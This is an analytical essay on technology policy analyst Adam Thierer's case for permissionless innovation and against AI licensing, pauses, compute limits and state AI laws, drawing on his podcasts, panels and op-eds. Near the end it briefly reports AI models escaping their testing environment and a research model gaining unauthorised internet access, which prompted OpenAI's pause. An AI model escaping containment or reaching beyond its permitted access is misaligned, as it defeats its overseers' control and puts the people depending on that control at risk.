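# Adam Thierer's case against precautionary AI policy in podcasts, panels and op-eds

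## Who Adam Thierer is and what he means by precaution and permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and release artificial intelligence (AI) systems without first getting the government's approval. He works at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and makes his case to general audiences through podcasts, panel discussions and op-eds. His argument relies largely on two terms. The precautionary principle is the rule that governments should restrict a new technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. Permissionless innovation, which Thierer prefers as the default, means that people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear.

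### Three decades in free-market think tanks

By his own account, Thierer entered the field by luck. In 1991, after missing out on a parliamentary internship, he found a place at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. He recalls in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that he worked on trade policy until a conversation about "this thing called the internet" changed his direction. He went on to the Heritage Foundation as a fellow in economic policy and to the Cato Institute as director of telecommunications studies. He moved to the Progress and Freedom Foundation in 2005, according to an older biographical note, Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer*, and later became its president. He then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before joining R Street in 2022. His current official biography, R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, also lists a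 visiting fellowship at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group.

Thierer's position predates the current AI debate. A running list of his writings, which he updated until April 2025, includes a September 2014 essay on the problems with precautionary regulation and a federal robotics commission (Thierer, 2022). A year later, in *Making the Case for Permissionless Innovation*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he called the American internet the best example of what happens when people can innovate without waiting for permission (Thierer, 2015). His book *Permissionless Innovation* reached its second edition in 2016. He has been unusually consistent, but he settled on his general rule before anyone had built the AI systems to which he now applies it.

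R Street shares this outlook. Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded it in June 2012, and R Street Institute's *About R Street* gives its mission as support for "free markets and limited, effective government". According to the same page, R Street accepts no government funding. The page links to its tax filings for 2012 to 2024 but names no donors. Some funders publish their grants. The Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* lists $600,000 in 2024 for R Street's work on American self-government and $25,000 in 2026 for a project on science and society. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *R Street Institute* records a two-year grant for general support from June 2025 and describes the institute as a gathering of "center-right thought leaders". General support can pay for any programme, and none of these records shows who funds the technology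 work or whether companies with a stake in AI rules are among the backers.

Thierer also takes part in the policy debates he describes. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, he said he had served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby. R Street Institute's *Impact Report 2025* credits the institute's scholars with "originating the idea of an AI moratorium", a fixed period in which states may not enforce certain AI laws, and calls Thierer "a key voice" in the debate over it. An annual report to supporters has an incentive to overstate the institute's influence, but it still gives listeners reason not to treat him as a neutral expert.

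### The two defaults

Thierer set out his fullest definitions in an essay, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He writes that under the precautionary principle, the law curtails or even disallows an innovation until its creators can prove that it will not cause "any theoretical harms". Permissionless innovation means that experimentation with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". A default is the rule that holds until somebody shows a reason to depart from it, and "generally" allows for such reasons. He pictures precaution as a red light and permissionless innovation as a green one. He concedes that many hybrids lie between them, but he cares about which light the default is closer to. He would still give courts, agencies and existing statutes a role, mostly after a harm has occurred.

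His definition of precaution is stricter than those in the sources he quotes. The essay takes its classic formulation from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin, whose participants called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically". He also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says all versions share the idea that regulators should act against potential harms even when the causal chain is unclear. Neither passage specifies what action to take. Under a mild version, a regulator with incomplete evidence might ask a company for a warning label, a safety test or regular reports while the product stays on sale. Under a strict version, the product stays off the market until the company proves it is safe. Proof against any *theoretical* harm is a stricter standard still,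 and probably no company could meet it, because a critic can always imagine another way for things to go wrong.

In the *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls precaution "Mother, may I", after a children's game in which players must ask permission before each step. The phrase describes the strict version of precaution. The closest equivalent in AI policy is licensing, which requires developers to get government approval before building or releasing a system. A rule that companies must publish their test results burdens them, perhaps heavily, but doesn't require them to get permission.

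In conversation, Thierer uses the term "precautionary principle" too broadly. In Pethokoukis's *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, from May 2024, he accuses the Biden administration of tackling algorithmic bias "preemptively through a precautionary principle approach". In the same answer, he says the administration's plan is to "jawbone a lot and try to threaten regulation". Companies may well dislike that kind of official pressure, but it is quite different from requiring them to get a permit.

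Thierer has a reply to the charge that he conflates mild and strict precaution. In the 2022 essay, he argues that the principle is vague in all its forms, that vagueness pushes officials to be overly cautious, and that they then add mandates until together these block progress much as a ban would. He cites a 2017 survey by consultants at Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. The survey is decent evidence that rules outlive the conditions that produced them. It offers little evidence on whether a reporting duty tends to turn into a system of permits, which he would need to show before treating every version of the principle as "mother, may I".

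### Who has to prove what

The two defaults differ most when there is little evidence. Before many people have used a product, nobody can show conclusively that it is safe or dangerous, so whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. Strict precaution bars a developer from releasing a product without demonstrating that it is safe, while permissionless innovation allows the release unless a regulator can demonstrate harm. Thierer says precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", and he wants the law to presume it innocent.

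He also applies the comparison to speech. On a March 2025 podcast from FIRE, he asked whether listeners would have wanted "prior restraint on everything on the internet". Prior restraint is the legal term for a government ban on speech before publication. By August 2026 the dispute had reached the release of individual AI models. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* introduces his discussion with Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, and Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech. The introduction raises the question of who should decide when a new model is safe enough to reach the market.

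Thierer gives two reasons why critics should carry the burden of proof. First, he argues that nobody sees the benefits lost when a technology is refused. If a rule keeps a useful medical program off the market, the patients it would have helped never learn of it, and no official has to answer for them. Second, the 2022 essay describes a learning curve in which a firm puts a product into use, discovers its faults, improves the design, lowers the cost and sells something better. On this view, a regulator who tries to list the faults in advance will guard against some that never arise and overlook others that do. Thierer therefore asks critics to prove a possible harm by risk analysis, rather than just name it, and to count the benefits that a restriction would forgo.

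For most software this is a good argument, because engineers find many errors only after release and can correct them quickly. But it assumes that people can survive and repair the errors. The essay reveals this assumption by quoting the writer Virginia Postrel's description of mistakes as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". If a single failure does permanent damage on a large scale, there may be no later version in which to apply the lesson. A defender of precaution can accept everything Thierer says about learning and still want a different rule for such failures.

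### The five-condition exception

Thierer accepts some variant of the precautionary principle for some technologies. In the *Weekend Interview* he says there are "higher grounds" for it when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This is a demanding test because a harm must meet all five conditions. A catastrophic and irreversible harm whose probability is unknown would not meet it, which matters for the gravest warnings about AI.

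He had worded the exception more loosely in a 2022 essay, which gives the same five conditions, adds a sixth, and joins them with "or" (the last item is "or directly threatening to life and limb"). Read literally, this wording makes any one condition enough, so a kitchen knife might qualify. Presumably he doesn't mean either version literally and treats the conditions as considerations that add up. The essay also applies the test only to "the most extreme precautionary controls", so a milder measure might not have to pass it.

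In the interview, Thierer classes weaponised robots as genuinely harmful, unlike tools that merely introduce new risks. In the 2022 essay, he argues that "killer robots", meaning autonomous military technology, already satisfy the test. They are an easy case because they are built to do harm, so its probability is hardly in dispute, and death is both tangible and irreversible. He also suggests in the essay that certain police uses of algorithmic profiling may qualify, but this is less clear. A wrongful arrest is tangible and immediate, but few people would call it catastrophic in the way that a war is, so profiling qualifies only if the test's criteria are joined by "or" rather than "and".

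Even when the exception applies, legislators must judge how strict the limits should be, because the five conditions do not specify this. For example, the essay accepts some limits on non-military uses of nuclear technology because misuse could pose grave danger, but in the interview Thierer complains that Americans have "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence. These views are compatible, since one can favour some limits and object to the ones a country adopted.

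A deeper problem is that Thierer's strict wording limits the exception to harms shown to be highly probable and immediate, whereas the precautionary principle was devised for harms whose causes and likelihood are still uncertain. Nearly any theory of regulation would let the government act once a harm meets that standard, so precaution adds little. The exception also leaves the burden of proof on critics, who must establish the high probability before any precaution begins. Thierer gives no figure for "highly probable" and doesn't say who would judge whether a technology meets the standard. His concession is real for weapons, but much smaller than it first appears for new technologies whose dangers are in dispute.

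### Where he makes the case

Thierer lists a dozen podcasts between May 2023 and April 2025, along with panels, webinars and many op-eds. Six of the op-eds appeared in The Hill, a Washington newspaper that covers Congress. The first, *A global clash of visions* (May 2021), urged the United States to build on its own internet policy instead of copying Europe or China. In July 2022 he asked why the country was following the European Union's lead, and in April 2023 he wrote more broadly about AI governance. He criticized "state and local meddling" in January 2024, returned to European officials that September, and warned in March 2025 against letting the states derail the AI revolution. More recently he has written about employment in R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, which the website CapX published in July 2026 and which disputes predictions of mass unemployment.

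Thierer's exact wording is harder to establish for the podcasts. Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 18*, The Dispatch's *Congress and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and R Street Institute's *Let People Prosper* come with summaries, and TechFreedom's *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* has brief show notes. These give his topics but not his wording. Four of the appearances in the table have full transcripts, though these can contain errors too. Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2025), in *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape*, warn that software generated their transcript and that it may contain errors. It lists Keegan McBride, Thierer's co-author on an article about AI treaties, as "Keegan McCardle".

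The Brookings panel in the table was about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The two 2026 podcasts are listed by the date R Street posted them.

| Date | Outlet | Subject | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 to March 2025 | The Hill, six op-eds | AI policy in the US, Europe and the states | Full text |
| 26 May 2023 | Federalist Society, Tech Roundup 18 | Senate hearing on AI regulation | Audio and summary |
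| 12 June 2023 | TechFreedom, Tech Policy Podcast #346 | The rush to regulate AI | Audio and show notes |
| 14 September 2023 | Brookings panel, on Thierer's list | Regulation of frontier models | Video; he speaks from minute 51 |
| 30 May 2024 | *Faster, Please!* #49, with Pethokoukis | Federal and state AI bills | **Full transcript**, lightly edited |
| 12 March 2025 | FIRE, *So to Speak* | Online speech and AI rules | **Full transcript** |
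| 1 April 2025 | *Lawfare Daily*, Frazier and colleagues | Federal AI plan and state laws | **Full transcript**, auto-generated |
| 15 September 2025 | The Dispatch | Congress, jobs and global competition | Audio and summary |
| 30 July 2026 | CapX op-ed, reposted by R Street Institute | AI and employment | Full text |
| 14 August 2026 | AEI podcast, posted by R Street Institute | Open models and rules before release | **Full transcript** |
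| 10 September 2026 | *Let People Prosper*, posted by R Street Institute | Data centres, workers and China | Video and summary |

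## Why he opposes licensing, pauses and limits on computing power

Frontier models are the hardest case for Thierer's general rule. Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers have proposed licensing the developers of these models, pausing development, and controlling the computing power used to train and run AI models. At a Brookings Institution webinar on 14 September 2023, Thierer warned that AI policy was threatening to become an "all-out war on computation and computing", according to Brookings' uncorrected transcript, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

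### The "war on computation"

Thierer used that phrase to cover licensing, global regulatory bodies, controls on chips and data centres, bans on open-source models (which anyone can download and alter) and surveillance of AI researchers. He also included confining the most powerful systems to a single "AI island", and recalled that *Time* had published talk of bombing data centres. Nobody on the panel had proposed an island or an air strike, and listing them alongside modest proposals makes the modest ones look worse.

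Thierer calls the extreme harms that critics fear "hypothetical". He argues that to prevent them, governments would have to stop every capable developer in the world, which would mean monitoring chips, laboratories and downloads everywhere. He regards that kind of control as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and unlike the harms it is meant to prevent, he calls this risk "very real". He also expects rivals such as China to stay out or cheat, so the countries that complied would only weaken themselves.

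These premises don't fit together perfectly, because if China and Russia ignore the controls, there is no global regime to become totalitarian. Thierer could answer that Americans would then face surveillance at home and dangerous models from abroad, which is a coherent fear but a smaller one than world tyranny. His point about rivals is stronger because it doesn't depend on catastrophe being hypothetical. Someone who takes the risk seriously still has to explain how a US rule would prevent an AI catastrophe that begins in China.

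### The Brookings debate

The economist Anton Korinek, who moderated, said that most participants on the call had signed a public statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This made Thierer the dissenter on a panel with Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist who directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had organised the statement.

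Hadfield wanted a national register of the largest models. Nobody could sell or buy the services of such a model unless its developer had registered it and told the regulator about its training data, size, known capabilities and the tests it had undergone. She compared this to the rule that a corporation must register before doing business in a state. A developer could lose its registration for supplying a forbidden user. She thought large providers of compute might register too, so that officials could deny a criminal group the chips it needed. Her main reason was that regulators could not oversee models they knew too little about, since companies had stopped publishing basic facts about their biggest models and academics could not rebuild those models to test them.

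Representative Ted Lieu, who spoke before the panel, doubted that a register would reveal much. He said that training ChatGPT had taken about 25,000 very expensive Nvidia chips, and that so few organisations could manage this that the government already knew who they were. Hadfield disagreed. Lieu's remark also weakens Thierer's claim about surveillance, because if only a handful of data centres can train a frontier model, a regulator can watch them without monitoring everyone else's computers.

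Hendrycks argued that competition makes AI companies cut corners on safety. Each would like to spend more on it but fears losing the lead to a less scrupulous rival. He thought that even OpenAI and Anthropic, which had begun with strong commitments to safety, had given in to this pressure, and that only shared standards with a referee could relieve it. He favoured rules on compute because the amount of it "strongly predicts" what a model can do, and because the United States has influence over the supply of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

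Thierer said he had seen no workable threshold, whether in parameters, tokens or processing speed, and that regulators should judge a system's "outputs and outcomes" and leave its design alone. He has a point about thresholds, since a fixed number becomes outdated as engineers get more from the same chips. But a rule about outcomes takes effect only after they happen, and Hendrycks was talking about outcomes that nobody could reverse.

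Thierer conceded more than his talk of war suggested. In his opening statement he said he was "all right with certain types of registration" and accepted that safety standards should sometimes go beyond best practices. When Korinek asked him about transparency at the end, he said, "I'm not going to make an argument against transparency in almost anything." He added that companies have trade secrets and security to protect, and that a rule must specify what they should disclose and how. He also claimed that no technology in history had received more study before widespread distribution. That may be true of AI as a subject, but Hadfield's complaint was about particular models, and a regulator can't learn from books on autonomy what a company trained last month.

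By the end, Hadfield had agreed that governments should not jump straight to licensing. She and Thierer were quite close on the immediate step but differed over what would follow. She called registration a "seed crystal" for a new agency and expected licensing to come later. Thierer believes that small mandates accumulate until they block progress, so her expectation gives him a reason to oppose registration too.

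### Which supercomputers count

To support his point about China, Thierer said that an announcement "a couple of weeks ago" had put 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers in China and only 118 in the United States. These figures come from an edition of the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking that TOP500 (2019) announced almost four years before the debate. By June 2023 the United States had more of these supercomputers than China, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot*. Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier holds onto number one spot on Top500 list* reported that the American lead grew in the next edition.

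| TOP500 edition | Systems in China | Systems in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 (the figures Thierer gave) | 227 | 118 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 126 |
| June 2023 (the latest at the time of the debate) | 134 | 150 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |

Even in 2019, the count overstated China's strength. American machines were larger on average and supplied 37.8 percent of the list's total performance, against 31.9 percent for China's. HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019) noted that most of the Chinese entries were web-scale or cloud systems. According to insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023), China was known to have built exascale machines before the United States did, each performing a billion billion calculations a second, but it had not submitted their results. China may therefore have been stronger in 2023 than the table suggests,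 but that doesn't justify relying on figures from 2019.

Hendrycks didn't dispute the numbers but said they presumably described machines built on ordinary processors (CPUs), which matter little for AI, and that American companies dominated in GPUs. Most machines on the 2019 list did run on CPUs alone, but 145 of the 500 had accelerators, nearly all Nvidia GPUs. The better objection is that the TOP500 ranks machines on a standard scientific calculation and relies on owners to enter them, so it is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model.

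The mistake weakens Thierer's evidence more than his conclusion, which depends only on China being able to build dangerous models and unwilling to stop. Both could be true even if China has fewer machines.

### Rivals and treaties

His better example at Brookings was Falcon-180B, an open-source model from the United Arab Emirates that had just overtaken Meta's Llama in size. He said Congress could restrict Meta but could hardly restrict a developer in the Gulf. Hendrycks countered that such models are a reason to control compute while the United States still can. His argument is stronger here, because Falcon's developers trained the model on Nvidia GPUs rented through Amazon's cloud service. An American rule on chips or cloud computing could therefore have applied to them without a treaty, though no rule could have recalled the copies after release.

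Thierer took his evidence on treaties from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, and South Africa also violated it. He got some details wrong. In the transcript, he describes the Soviet weapons as chemical, and he names Israel as a signatory, though it has never signed. The Soviet case is still serious, because a major power spent years violating a ban on weapons capable of mass killing.

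The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it shows that a treaty without inspections can fail. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have them, and under it the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical stockpiles in July 2023, two months before the panel. But Syria joined that convention and went on using chemical weapons, so inspections don't guarantee compliance. For AI, a large data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory that grows bacteria, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are computing, which is harder than counting them. Hendrycks added that China has its own reasons to fear an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over military AI. Thierer can reasonably doubt that shared fear is enough, but he treated Chinese refusal as settled when nobody had yet tested it.

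### Who gains from control

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Licensing encourages it because a large company can spare the money and time for a licence more easily than a new one, and because officials consult experts at established firms when they write the conditions. Korinek raised the danger of entrenching existing companies before Thierer spoke. Thierer makes a related argument about state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that officials with a stake in AI companies would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks people discover such things through markets, and he notes that AI companies are among those who favour government control.

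The mechanism is plausible, but how strong the effect is depends on the rule. A register that covers only the few developers who can afford a frontier training run puts no direct burden on a start-up. The biggest companies also sometimes oppose regulation, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047, California's first major bill on frontier models.

Thierer found stronger evidence of a different danger, that officials would use their discretion against companies they dislike. On 12 June 2026 the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer said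 the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic", and he warned about the position of "politically unfavored actors". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes him and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who both predicted that unexplained controls would make companies slow to release new models. The government later lifted the controls. At almost the same time, the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released highly capable open models, which is roughly what Thierer's argument predicts when one country restricts its own developers.

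Thierer and Chilson also objected in 2026 to a "Sword of Damocles" hanging over every laboratory. Thierer had used the same image at Brookings to describe the threats behind companies' voluntary commitments, and had said then that "some of that's okay". His views can be reconciled, since the 2026 objection was to a threat that could be carried out at any time for no stated reason. But that is an argument against arbitrary power, and a defender of licensing could use it to ask for published criteria and a right of appeal, which would leave officials less discretion than they had in June 2026.

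### Computing as speech

In *AI Policy and Innovation*, the R Street Institute's notes to a podcast interview, Thierer says that "the freedom to code, the freedom to compute and the freedom to innovate" should be America's default policy. He jokes about having to ask a homeowners' association, "Can I code today?" At Brookings he compared compute controls to the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict strong encryption software. These arguments rest on the idea that people now use computers to write, publish, calculate and find things out, so a government that limits computation also limits speech and knowledge.

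How well this free-speech argument works depends on what the government restricts. A ban on releasing a model's code and weights (the numbers it has learned in training) looks much like a ban on publication, and American courts are very hostile to those. A rule about who may operate 25,000 specialised chips looks more like industrial regulation, such as the fire code that newspaper printing plants must meet. Thierer would need to show that a compute threshold singles out ideas or is so low that it catches ordinary users. The proposals he faced at Brookings did neither.

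### An unlikely catastrophe

Thierer's exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate and catastrophic is little help with a disaster that is improbable but vast. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people, and a safety rule would halve that chance but also delay useful medicines, causing 100,000 deaths. On average, the rule would prevent 500,000 deaths, five times as many as it would cause. Yet a 1 in 1,000 danger is not "highly probable", so on a strict reading the exception does not apply, and the deaths the rule would prevent are never weighed against those it would cause.

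The same arithmetic can support Thierer's case. If the original chance is 1 in 5,000, the rule saves as many people as it kills. At 1 in 100,000, it saves 5,000 and kills 100,000. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, and an advocate who is free to choose both the probability and the death toll can justify almost any restriction.

Cass Sunstein, whom Thierer quotes on precaution, rejects the strong precautionary principle in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) because regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against all risk would forbid the regulation too. But he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators may give special weight to the worst case even when they cannot assign it a probability, as long as they also count the costs of the precaution. This is a better answer to Thierer than the strict version he usually attacks, because it requires regulators to consider the costs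 he accuses his opponents of forgetting.

His best reply is that control could also end in catastrophe. If the rule in the illustration brought a 1 in 2,000 chance of a tyranny that killed a billion people, that risk would cancel the whole gain. Anyone who counts the remote disasters a rule might prevent must also count those it might cause. This reply is strong against a world authority with power over every chip, but weak against a national register, which would hardly lead to totalitarian rule. To apply his own standard evenly, Thierer must also call this danger hypothetical, because no global AI tyranny has ever existed.

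### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* quotes Thierer's objection that the bill would create a Frontier Model Division with "sweeping powers to regulate advanced AI systems". He wanted the law to rely on "actual evidence of harm". Legislators removed the division before passing the bill, so that criticism applies more to the early version than to the one Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Thierer ranked the veto among the five most important moments in digital technology policy.

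A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter law. It requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It does not require developers to get a permit. The law is close to what Thierer said at Brookings he could accept, and some of his usual allies like it. The free-market Reason Foundation praises it in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for leaving room to experiment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports and tips.

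Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate AI Strategy and the ‘Race’ for Global Leadership* reports that Thierer has nevertheless named California among the states whose "sweeping frameworks" concern him. His objection is partly about which government makes the rules. Because he accepts transparency and certain types of registration, he has little ground for calling the substance of SB 53 precautionary, unless he thinks it will grow into something else.

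### The bill to ban superintelligence

In August 2026, Thierer discussed open models with Milton Mueller and Shane Tews for AEI. By then, employees at several leading AI companies were asking for more government oversight. According to the R Street Institute summary, the three considered whether existing law and liability could deal with the harms without giving officials broad authority over releases, and whether rules before release would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Within weeks, a far more drastic proposal was before Congress.

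Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Individuals who tried to evade the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop development abroad.

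Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman responded on 28 September in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They fairly call the pause "indeterminate", because the sponsors give a condition for ending it but no date. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. A pause would disrupt that spending, but spending is not the same as benefit, and a delay would not eliminate all of it. They also see a contradiction in Bernie Sanders wanting both to restrict AI companies and to fund public programmes from their profits. This is more a trade-off than a contradiction, since governments tax tobacco while discouraging smoking and accept the lower revenue.

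The bill's definition is probably its weakest point. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban, which is quite plausible for the leading models of late 2026. One can also reject the bill without sharing Thierer's premises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent and unilateral ban. Thierer's case against Sanders and Casar is therefore much easier to win than his case against Hadfield.

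### "Hypothetical" after OpenAI's pause

Thierer and Thielman published their attack during a pause. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. There had been a similar failure earlier in the year, when two OpenAI models escaped their testing environment, as host Sebastian Mallaby describes on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* connects that case and three later ones with calls for the government to help slow frontier development.

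After these events, a developer losing containment of a powerful model is no longer "hypothetical", though extinction can still fairly be called that, because limited internet access does not come close to demonstrating it. Thierer had also asked at Brookings what a pause could mean: "Pause what, when, where, and how." OpenAI's pause answered that for one company, since it had a specific target and lasted eleven days.

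Thierer could fairly cite the episode as support for his view. A company found a fault, stopped, changed its procedures and resumed without a licensing agency telling it to. This fits the learning curve he describes, and it worked because the failure was small enough to learn from. The company also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and none of its competitors had to stop.

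## Why he prefers existing law and a single national policy

Thierer wants government as well as companies to handle AI safety. He wants officials to use the laws they already have, write new ones only where those fall short, and leave the main decisions about AI to the federal government. The last part is the hardest to defend, because Congress has passed very little AI law that could replace the states' laws.

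### Existing law first

In an April 2025 Lawfare interview with Frazier and colleagues, Thierer said officials should begin by enforcing existing statutes on civil rights, deceptive practices and consumer harm. They should then list what those statutes cover and which agencies need more staff or technical knowledge. Legislators should write new law only for the gaps that remain. He complains that many state AI bills "put the cart before the horse" by starting with new law.

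A few months earlier, Thierer had explained how to recognise a gap in existing law. In *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), he praised the task force for asking whether AI has created a new problem or merely changed an old one. He gave the example of a driverless car, which is a computer on wheels but still a car, and governments have regulated cars for a century. But he thinks sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent go beyond what older laws can handle and will probably need new ones.

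In the same interview, Thierer argues that the law should regulate outcomes, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance where in a model the harm will arise. He calls this the most important principle for AI regulation and takes it from Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the task force. Thierer had also urged a focus on outcomes at Brookings. For hiring software, this means an employer who discriminates is liable whatever program it used, but doesn't have to audit the program first.

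The principle works well when the victim can see the harm. A job applicant whom a program rejects because of her race has a civil rights claim, but she may never learn that a program scored her, let alone how. She needs records to prove her case, so enforcing a rule about outcomes often depends on a modest rule about process, such as a requirement that employers keep those records.

Gillian Hadfield, who debated Thierer at Brookings, objected that existing legal tools cannot keep up with autonomous systems, because courts look for a responsible person and take one case at a time, while the software acts quickly and on its own.

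Where a gap in existing law doesn't call for a new statute, Thierer would rely on soft law (voluntary standards and agreed norms that no court enforces directly). His main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps companies identify and reduce the risks of their systems. In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he proposed that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee the safety of frontier models and run a working group to agree on common definitions for federal and state rules. Companies can ignore voluntary standards, and he allows that Congress might give CAISI more authority or add transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules".

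### The pacing problem

Technology usually changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. Lawyers call this the "pacing problem", but Thierer calls it a benefit because the delay gives developers time to experiment and users time to find out what is useful. Legislators can then respond to harms that have actually occurred.

Thierer's claim that law can't keep up with technology seems to conflict with his faith in existing law, because it implies that decades-old statutes should be the least suitable of all. The best answer is that a law against fraud goes out of date much more slowly than a technical rule, because it describes a harm rather than a machine. This answer is convincing for fraud and discrimination, but much less so for harms that no legislature had thought to prohibit, such as the deepfakes he mentions.

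He thinks state lawmaking weakens the benefit of legislative delay, which lasts only while every important legislature is slow. Congress usually is slow, but a company that sells its product nationally loses that benefit as soon as one large state acts. He told Frazier and colleagues that the federal government set policy for the early internet while the states played a secondary role, whereas with AI the states had hundreds of bills pending before Congress had settled on anything.

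### Colorado and Virginia

Colorado passed the law that Thierer cites most often. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required developers and the businesses using their systems to guard against discrimination. Many of those businesses would have had to complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and risks. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime". He later asked Congress to override laws like it.

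Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025. Thierer calls it one of several "copycat" measures from a group of state lawmakers working together. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, citing the burden on small businesses, the effect on investment and the danger of a patchwork of differing state and local AI laws that apply to the same product. In Texas, the sponsor of another such bill had already removed most of the provisions that resembled Colorado's.

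Colorado's law never took effect. The legislature delayed it, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new version shifts the focus from the technology to its real-world effects, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law.

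Thierer can fairly say that Colorado shows what happens when a state legislates too early. Companies spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect, and the governor who signed them wanted the federal government to intervene. But Colorado corrected its mistake without Congress, and in a direction Thierer favours. Virginia's governor stopped a similar bill from becoming law. In both cases, state governments responded to the costs he describes, which weakens the argument that only a federal ban on state AI laws can contain them.

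### What a patchwork costs a small firm

Thierer's argument about the cost of differing state laws applies even if no single law is bad. A start-up might sell software for sorting job applications in three states. The first state regulates any tool that is a "substantial factor" in a hiring decision, the second regulates only tools that make the decision themselves, and the third sets different duties for developers and distributors. The company would have to pay a lawyer to classify the same product three times, and might then need to write two or three impact assessments in different formats. Thierer adds that some bills even define "artificial intelligence" differently.

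These costs are largely fixed, so they burden the smallest firms most. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer write that a simple change to a privacy policy can cost an average start-up more than $6,000 in legal fees. If 20 states each required a separate change, the total would be more than $120,000. Google would hardly notice that expense, but the same money might pay a start-up's engineer for most of a year.

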